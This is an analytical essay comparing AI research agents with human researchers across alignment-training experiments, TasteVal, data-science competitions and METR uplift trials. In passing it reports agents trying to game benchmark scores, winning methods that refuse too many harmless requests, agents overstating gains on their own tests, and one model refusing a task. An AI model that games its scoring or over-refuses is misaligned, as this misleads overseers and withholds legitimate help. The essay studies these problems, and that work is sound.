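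Another experiment in the August study used a much stronger comparison. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet had to reduce all ten failures at once. It could create training examples but not change the training method.

Progress was measured with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full production training, closed 72%.

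This comparison is with a whole team, because the production training is the combined work of Anthropic's staff. The AI came close to matching the team's result with only about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But reliability matters more than efficiency when a company is deciding whether a model is safe to release, and the AI's solution left 35% of the gap open, a quarter more than the 28% left by the company's.

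The comparison also favours the AI in some ways. Sonnet chose its best solution using scores from the audit, so some of its 65% may be luck. It also only had to reduce the failures that the audit covered, whereas Anthropic has to train a model that behaves well in every situation its customers might put it in. Finally, Sonnet started from a model that had already received some alignment training, so part of the result is due to the staff's work.

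Sonnet was only allowed to write examples, and 60 hours is very little time, so a later model with more freedom might well pass 72%. The company could also combine the agent's work with its own procedure by adding the agent's 2,400 examples to its usual training and checking whether the released model improved. If it did, the company should adopt the examples, even though the agent lost the direct comparison.

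The same agents can thus do far better than the average proposal from an experienced researcher and somewhat worse than the company that built them. A manager hiring help for a measurable problem can rely on the comparison with researchers' proposals, but a company thinking of replacing its alignment staff needs the comparison with the agents' developer, covering much more than one audit.

### Choosing what to measure

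In both studies, people decided what counted as success, and a bad choice would have made the results much worse. Chen and colleagues showed this by having one team work on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of the usual three. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% on one of the other two, and on the third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 12%.

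In a repeat of the test, three larger teams worked on jailbreaks, each using a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the other two. A company relying on one badly chosen measure could have seen its agents make excellent progress for two days and still ended up with a model that was no safer. The people who insisted on several different measures prevented this, a contribution that a comparison of search skill would not measure.

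People also had to anticipate side effects. The easiest way to make a model look safe is to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. When 12 agents spent a week reducing ten failures in a larger open model, the highest-scoring solution reached 48 points but refused too many harmless requests. The best solution that passed every check scored only 21.6. Without the refusal check, which Chen and colleagues had set up beforehand, the agents would have reported more than double the improvement and delivered a less useful model.

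The check on general ability could detect only large losses. The winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions on all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. Each loss was within the margin of error, so the methods passed, but losses on all ten are unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues wrote in their original abstract that the methods preserve general ability, and in the revised paper that they "largely" preserve it.

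Higher benchmark scores did not always mean safer behaviour either. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on several of the agents' methods, good and bad. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| | Untrained model | Method near the middle of the ranking | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

A mid-ranked method achieved nearly all the improvement on prompt injection and did at least as well as the top-ranked method on deception. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this pattern holds more widely, because so few methods were tested. If it does, the agents' long work to get from a decent method to the top-ranked one may have added little real safety. The comparison with people would also be less informative, since a human idea that scored far lower on the benchmarks might do nearly as well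 in an audit. Auditing the 30 human ideas would be an inexpensive way to find out.

These results support letting agents search for training methods once people have agreed on several good measures of a failure and on what a fix must not damage. A company that does this should expect the agents to find methods faster and more cheaply than its researchers would. Some agents in both studies tried to game the scoring, so the company needs to check how a method earned its score. People can still do this, and Wen and colleagues say they understood and verified the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to invent them.

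The studies don't support letting agents choose the measures of success. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem for the April study that was "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single objective measure. Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint on alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, researchers will spend more of their time designing evaluations, a task on which neither study compared humans with AI.

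*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how people direct AI agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. A badly chosen measure is the kind of undetected error that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

Some failures have no measure, perhaps because they are new or too rare for anyone to have seen enough cases to build a test. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the record of earlier AI generations to predict which failures the next generation will have. Human researchers and AI agents could also be compared on this task. Each group could study one generation of models, list the failures they expected in the next, and propose a test for each failure. Evaluators could score both lists once the new models had been in use for a few months.

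## AI research agents against median, expert and best-human results

In the larger of the alignment trials, agents could test and revise their ideas, but the human researchers could not. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) let both people and AI models do this, and gave them the same problems, the same budget for experiments and the same AI programmer to write the code.

TasteVal measures experimental research taste, the skill of designing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. An earlier essay, *TastyBench*, explains that this skill matters to AI companies because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same computing power. Better taste therefore has much the same effect as more chips.

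### Researchers who write no code

TasteVal has eight tasks that resemble work at a leading AI company, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published a similar, unused task. In that task, the researcher selects 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a pool of about five billion, in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good text in all nine languages. The TasteVal tasks are crisp, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes.

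In each run, a researcher, either a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from mid-2026, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports what happened without interpreting it. The researcher then decides what to try next, and this repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100, a processor for training AI. Because every researcher uses the same programmer, a model can't win by programming faster than the experts.

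Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and whose research experience matched their tasks. They paid each expert to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but an AI wrote all their code. The baseline therefore represents a person working with an AI programmer, which is closer to how AI companies now work than a person working alone.

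### How the compute multiplier works

Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needs / computing the model needs

The expert's and the model's runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. The model's multiplier is the time the expert took to reach that score divided by the time the model took. If the expert finishes 40 hours with a score of 100 and the model passes 100 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours with a score of 70, which the expert had passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

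A separate measure, the performance multiplier, compares final results regardless of how much computing they took. A deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's final result scores 1. Each model had six runs at each task.

| Model | Released | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
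| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | Summer 2026 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By October 2026 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline, at an average cost of $282 a run. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, so the model did the work for about a thirtieth of the price. The next three models also scored above 1, but their intervals extend below it, so they may be no better than the experts. (Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks. Leaving that task out for everyone lowers its multiplier only to 2.25.)

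The figure of 2.3 is a geometric mean over very different tasks. A model that was 10.6 times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another would also average 2.3. Multipliers on individual tasks often differ by even more, so a laboratory that specialises in one kind of research needs the results for that kind.

### Faster progress, slightly better results

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final performance has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. If both trends continued for a year, the compute multiplier would grow 16-fold and final performance 1.8-fold.

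The two measures can differ this much because progress on a task slows over time. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 15 hours and 1 after 40. A model that is always 0.05 ahead reaches 1 after 15 hours, so its compute multiplier is 40/15, or about 2.7, although its final result is only 5% better.

A company short of chips should care about the compute multiplier, since it could run more projects on the same hardware. A company that needs a result beyond what its researchers can achieve should look at final performance, where Opus 5.5 is only 14% ahead of the experts. The 3-month trend does not imply that AI will soon find solutions far better than any expert's.

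### A good expert, not the best in the field

TasteVal had 24 experts and eight tasks, so an average of three people attempted each task. By the n/(n + 1) result, the best of three people picked at random is at about the 75th percentile of the group they were drawn from. The TasteVal baseline therefore represents a good expert and is weak evidence about the strongest researcher in each specialism.

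The comparison also favoured people, because it set a model's average run against the best human run. If a model were exactly as good as each of three experts, a run of the model would beat all three only a quarter of the time. Opus 5.5's average run still beat the best human run, so it is probably well ahead of a typical expert.

The interval of 1.15 to 4.37 accounts for chance differences between tasks and between runs of the model. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the experts' results fixed when they calculated it, so it doesn't account for the possibility that other experts might have done better or worse. If the experts had been 15% more efficient, the lower end would have fallen to 1.

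Jaffe and Sherburn plot the median human attempt but don't calculate a multiplier against it. A model that beats the best expert must also beat the median, and models that scored a little below 1, such as Opus 4.8, may too. In their appendix, they tried other ways of linking models to the human baseline, including comparing every model directly with the experts. The median doubling-time estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months, so the speed of improvement is more certain than the date when AI passed the experts.

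The experts were still better in one respect. The strongest of them first measured how much a result varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This does little harm in TasteVal, because a final test on new data exposes false improvements. A safety assessment often has no such test, so failing to repeat experiments could do much more harm there.

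### Effort and time

Whether Claude Opus 5.0 beats the experts depends on how long it thinks. Its compute multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It was about 1.4 times as efficient as the maximum-effort version, though that gain could be due to chance, and it cost 53% more.

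In *RE-Bench* (2024), an earlier comparison on research engineering tasks, agents built on 2024 models beat human experts when both had two hours. When both had more time, the experts caught up and then outperformed the agents.

TasteVal shows no such reversal within its 40-hour computing budget. The median expert worked for 67 hours on that budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs short at various points from 10 hours onwards, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. They found no clear evidence that a larger budget would put the experts ahead, though projects lasting several months could still turn out differently.

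AI has a much larger advantage if a company spends the same amount on AI as on human experts. One expert run costs as much as about 32 runs of Opus 5.5, and the company could keep whichever of those scored best. Comparing against a single expert run still understates the difference, because the human baseline needed about three expert runs, or roughly $27,000, per task.

### Hiding the score

Researchers often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn changed four of the tasks so the model could not see how its work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts had not worked under the same conditions. If hiding the score also halved the experts' efficiency, the model would still be about level with them. Running a few experts through the altered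 tasks would show whether it does.

The models responded by building their own tests. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, made them mostly from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when models built AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. As Claude Opus 4.8 revised its agents, their scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on its own tests but only 3.2 points on tests it couldn't see.

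### Ninth out of 29, or about average

In October 2025, 29 teams spent ten days on 17 data science challenges in areas such as healthcare and insurance. In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) later calculated where AI systems working without human help would have placed. Three of the systems were agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7, that could run and revise code. Other models each wrote a single program in response to one prompt.

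| Entry | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.860 | 1st |
| MorphMind, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code, an agent using the same model | 0.458 | 10th |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026), one prompt | 0.415 | 11th |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), one prompt | 0.183 | 14th |
| Median team | 0.156 | 15th |

On a typical challenge, MorphMind did about as well as the middle team among those that entered. Its overall score of 0.510 was more than three times the median team's 0.156, but that median is misleadingly low because many teams skipped challenges. On each challenge, the best entrant scored 1, the others scored less according to their rank, and a team that didn't enter scored 0. If all 29 teams had entered every challenge, their average score would have been about 0.52.

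Both statements about the median can guide a decision. If a company has 17 different problems and one small team, it should be impressed by an agent that handles all of them passably. But a company with one important problem should compare the agent with people who chose to work on that problem, and the agent is about average among them.

The teams could also use AI, so the human baseline is people with the AI available in October 2025. The agents had newer models but only ten minutes per challenge. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone, but they did not test people working without AI. The best teams, using older AI, did beat newer AI working alone for ten minutes. Several top teams reported that people diagnosed problems and AI carried out the fixes.

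### Best runs and average runs

An agent's average result can be poor even if its best result is excellent. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five award-winning or highly rated AI papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method, leaving the data, the scoring code and the older methods it improved on. An agent built on GPT-5 (August 2025) then tried three times per paper to find its own improvement on the older methods.

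Only one of the 15 runs beat the older methods. That run, on explaining a model's predictions from time series, also beat the paper's own method on one measure, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. On the task's other main measure, the agent's best score was below even the older methods'. Across the five tasks, the agent's average run reached 39% of the published method's score, and the best of three runs reached 76%.

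Even 76% overstates how well the agent did. One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones. The agent averaged 31% accuracy and reached 80% at best, compared with 88% for the published method. The agent had the code for an older method that already reached 87%, so a user would have done better to run that code.

With the scoring code available, a company could run the agent three times and keep the best result. But if each run has a 1 in 15 chance of beating the older methods, there is only a 19% chance that at least one of the three will beat them.

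Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the agent a short description of the published method's central idea. The agent still failed to beat the older methods, which suggests that GPT-5 had more trouble carrying out ideas than thinking of them. In one run, the agent understood the idea but built a data generator that never produced any data. Agents using two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, had similar problems.

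### Against the best human results

Published records are the most direct way to compare AI with the best human work. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) reports 72 attempts by agents to design machine learning methods on six tasks. Ten attempts matched or beat the published human record. Eight of these were on one task, identifying emotions in text. On three of the six tasks, no attempt matched the record. The best agent's error in forecasting one time series was 35% higher than the record.

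In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, AI has done better. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, recount how about ten thousand OpenAI agents proved in 88 hours that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Mathematicians had been trying to settle this for decades. (Others were close to the same result, and the credit is in dispute.)

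On crisp AI research tasks, the best current agents outperform the median expert and probably a good expert too. They match the best human result on some tasks but not reliably. None of these studies compares them with a whole research staff. The newest models may do better than the ones tested. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, too late for TasteVal (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). But crisp tasks favour the agents, and Fable 5.2 was among the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong (2026) tested them on office work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

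### Six days on an open question

Claude Opus 4.8 was about level with the best experts in TasteVal's final results, but the same model failed badly at open-ended research in two case studies from the summer of 2026. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

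One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent had no trouble with the engineering. It repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, a marked change from the GPT-5 agent of a year earlier. Its first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but it dismissed most of them after small, unconvincing tests and spent days elaborating on the rest. In the persona study, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

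The agent could also ask other AI systems to review its drafts, and they identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found. It responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026, had most of the same problems, although it spent its budget too quickly rather than too slowly.

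The human standard in these studies was very high. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test what a person could do in six days. A fairer comparison would give other researchers the same question and deadline, then have the original authors grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them. Two papers is also a very small sample. Still, although conference reviewers often disagree about good papers, these were not borderline cases.

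Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure is evidence only about the model tested, on the date of the test. Jaffe and Sherburn's results support them, since Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as Opus 4.8 only months later. But neither the models nor the experts needed much originality to do well in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' solutions and all the experts' final ones, and it found no component that was new to the literature. Progress on TasteVal may therefore not carry over to questions that need a new idea.

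### Choosing the problem

The agents in the case studies started from a good question. Research taste also includes deciding which questions deserve the time, which TasteVal doesn't measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, matched experienced researchers' preference 60% of the time. The estimate for another human researcher is 77%, and guessing would score 50%.

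With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be between about 50% and 70%. The test also measures agreement with researchers rather than whether a proposal would have succeeded, so an AI with better judgement than the researchers could score badly. This is plausible because agents in one of the alignment trials succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. A better test would let people and AI each choose from the same list of proposals, have the same agents carry out all of them, and compare the results.

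An invented example shows how much poor choices could matter. Suppose every choice is between two projects, and the better one is worth 10. People choose the better one 77% of the time and AI 60%, but AI completes 2.3 projects with the computing power people need for one. The table gives the average value produced with that much computing power.

| Who chooses | Who does the research | Worse project is worth 1 | Worse project does 20 worth of harm |
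|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| AI | AI | 14.7 | −4.6 |
| People | AI | 18.2 | 7.1 |

A company could reasonably let AI choose research projects if a bad choice only wastes time, because AI's speed more than makes up for its weaker judgement. If a bad choice does serious harm, as a misleading study of a model's safety might, the AI does more harm than good, and its speed adds to the harm. In both cases, the company does best when people choose the projects and AI carries them out, as long as people can choose fast enough to keep the AI busy.

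## What uplift studies and measures of acceleration compare

A company where people choose the projects and AI carries them out will want to know how much more the two achieve together than people achieved alone. An uplift study tries to measure this by comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it. Its baseline depends on who is in the control group and which tools they may use. People with a search engine and last year's model set a much higher baseline than people with a textbook, so a new model will seem to help less when the control group has better tools.

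A large uplift doesn't mean that an AI is ready to replace the people it helps. Suppose a researcher finishes 10 experiments a month alone and 30 with an AI. Either of the AIs in this table could be responsible:

| | Researcher alone | Researcher with AI | AI alone | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that needs direction | 10 | 30 | 5 | 3× |
| AI that needs none | 10 | 30 | 30 | 3× |

Removing the researcher would reduce the company's output by five sixths in one case and not at all in the other. An uplift study can distinguish these cases only if it also tests the AI working alone.

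### Novices and experts

Uplift also depends on who gets the help. Suppose an AI gives the right answer to 70% of the questions in some field. A novice who could answer 10% of them alone, and who copies the AI's answers, gets 70%. An expert who could answer 80% alone, and who asks the AI only when she is stuck, gets at most 94%, assuming the AI does as well on the questions she can't answer as on the rest. The novice's score has risen sevenfold, and the expert's by less than a fifth.

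On other work, experts gain more from AI than novices do. Suppose an AI offers five designs for an experiment, and only one is good. An expert who would need a working day to design her own, but can recognise the good one in an hour, becomes about eight times as fast at this part of her job. A novice who can't tell the designs apart has a one-in-five chance of picking the good one. Much alignment research is probably like this, because the benefit of an AI's suggestions on a fuzzy task depends on the judgement of the person choosing among them.

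### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who had very little to learn from an AI about their own work. The developers listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, mostly small enough to finish in an hour or two, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. The baseline was therefore the same group of developers working on their own projects without AI.

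METR (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by about 20%. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the developers' estimates were clearly wrong.

METR presented the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and it is now dated. METR also ran an AI agent alone on a small set of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. For a company thinking about replacing people with AI, this finding is more useful than the slowdown.

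In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18% (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

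Some developers refused to take part, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, seven take 9 hours each and three take 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer keeps the three 1-hour tasks out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only 10%.

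Time also became hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. A task that took the agent three hours and the developer twenty minutes could be recorded as either. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

More pay and shorter trials would help, but the problem gets worse as AI improves, because the people still willing to work without AI are increasingly those it helps least. They are an odd baseline for a company where everyone uses AI.

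A newer design compares people using different AI models, so nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

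The baseline here is a person with an older AI, which suits a manager deciding whether to pay for the newer model. This comparison doesn't measure how much either group gained over people without AI, or how much the human hours added to what the AI could do alone. Running Fable 5 alone on the same script would help answer the second question and cost much less than recruiting more people.

### Better than virologists, little help to novices

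In biology, an AI has outscored experts without measurably helping beginners. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22% of questions chosen to match their own specialisms. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored about 44%.

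*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models from that period could help people do real laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

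The two results are compatible because the studies used different baselines and measured different things. The virologists competed against the model on written questions, while the novices had to know what to ask, carry out the answer by hand, and notice when a culture had gone wrong. A model that can explain a failed experiment better than an expert is of limited use to someone who hasn't noticed the failure.

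The trial is weaker evidence that AI gives novices no help at all. Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, so a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results for individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models tested are also more than a year old.

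A developer worried about misuse by amateurs should give more weight to the trial than to the written test. Neither is much use for deciding on a handoff, because the company would be replacing its experts, who already know what to ask, and would need to see the AI run a whole project.

### Asking the staff

Trials take months, so companies also ask their own researchers how much AI helps. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate the work of an entry-level researcher. METR concluded in a May review that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

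The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic would therefore have received the same reassuring answers whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

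Five of the 16 first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misread the threshold or changed their minds, but it didn't question the people whose answers implied low risk. One of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. The introduction also told staff that the survey was a main input on ruling the capability in or out, and the question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

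METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a field of research.

Surveys that ask for a speedup have a different weakness, because people must guess how fast they would have worked without AI. In a LessWrong post, wunan describes an early Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, and doubts both figures. By March 2026 the median answer was 4x. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to explain more clearly what the figure meant and suggested that a third party run the surveys. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12x.

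METR's first trial gives some idea of how far off such answers can be. The developers in it thought AI had cut their time to 80% of normal, but their time had risen to 119%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their reported 4 times would really be 2.7 times. But they have had far more practice with far better tools, and nobody has measured whether they make the same error.

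### From more code to more research

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, concluded that this implies much less than an eightfold increase in research, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

Kwa starts with a standard economic model in which research needs both code and other work, such as thinking and running experiments. If *M* is the increase in code, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and AI doesn't help with anything else, then:

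researcher uplift = M^β

If researchers spend half their time coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8, so AI is as useful as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything.

The model assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, but changing this assumption makes surprisingly little difference. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will have moved their time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must now be coding at least 20 times as fast, which frees many hours for thinking. If extra code is a good substitute for thinking, they will have moved towards coding, and a speedup of about five times is enough to explain the eightfold output. Kwa gets an uplift between 2.75 and 2.91 across this range. (This is partly luck, since the two effects cancel almost exactly when output rises about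 7.4-fold.)

The estimate is more sensitive to the other inputs. Kwa fixes the coding share at half for simplicity and acknowledges that AI may write wordier code than people do. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing eight by 1.8 gives about 4.4 times as much useful code.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift if code output rose 8-fold | Uplift if useful code rose 4.4-fold |
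|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR now make project diagrams and web interfaces that they would never have written by hand, and people may code more because it has become fun. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is almost worthless, an eightfold increase in code shrinks to 2.7-fold, and the uplift with a coding share of half is only 1.6. But AI surely helps with some work other than coding, and a speedup of 1.3 times on everything else would raise Kwa's figure of 2.8 to 3.2.

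Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5, and thinks one below 2 is unlikely. In April Anthropic had said that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. Both can be true, because research also needs computing power. Kwa calculates, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, that an uplift of 2.8 would speed up overall research and development by only 1.8 times, and that doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5. Cotra's estimate of the uplift needed for a doubling is higher, at four to nine times, largely because she asks what would double the growth of AI capabilities, which comes partly from larger training runs.

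Anthropic could easily narrow the range by recording how its researchers now spend their time. If they spend 17% of it coding, Kwa's model implies that they code 23 times as fast as before, and if they spend 83%, less than five times as fast. But the model doesn't show whether anyone checks the code. Kwa notes that if coding gets fast enough, researchers may have no time to read any of the code, so a high uplift could partly reflect a handoff to AI that nobody decided on.

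### A company compared with its own past

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic measures how fast the company's models improve, rather than individual productivity. The baseline is the company between March 2024 and October 2025, with the staff, computers and AI it had then. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

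The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, so the company made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. The inclusion of unreleased models matters here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in the spring followed by progress at the old rate, whereas the internal ones make that reading hard to sustain. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

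The acceleration estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 was 20% faster than measured, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

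METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive the same figure from METR's estimates.

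Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The public therefore has a very uncertain expert judgement, from evaluators who saw far more than anyone else outside the company. That judgement is enough to justify raising an alarm, and Anthropic has since announced that it meets its own threshold for acceleration. But the judgement would be weak support for handing research to AI systems.

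METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how far the scores carry over to other work. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. News reports made the estimate sound broader. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

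### Faster is not safer

These kinds of evidence can contribute to a handoff decision in different ways:

| Evidence | What the AI-assisted work is compared with | What it can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Similar people with fewer or older tools | Which tasks people should do with AI |
| Staff survey | Each person's guess about working without AI | An early warning, if the questions are neutral and precise |
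| Code output | The company's output before AI | A rough estimate of how much labour AI adds |
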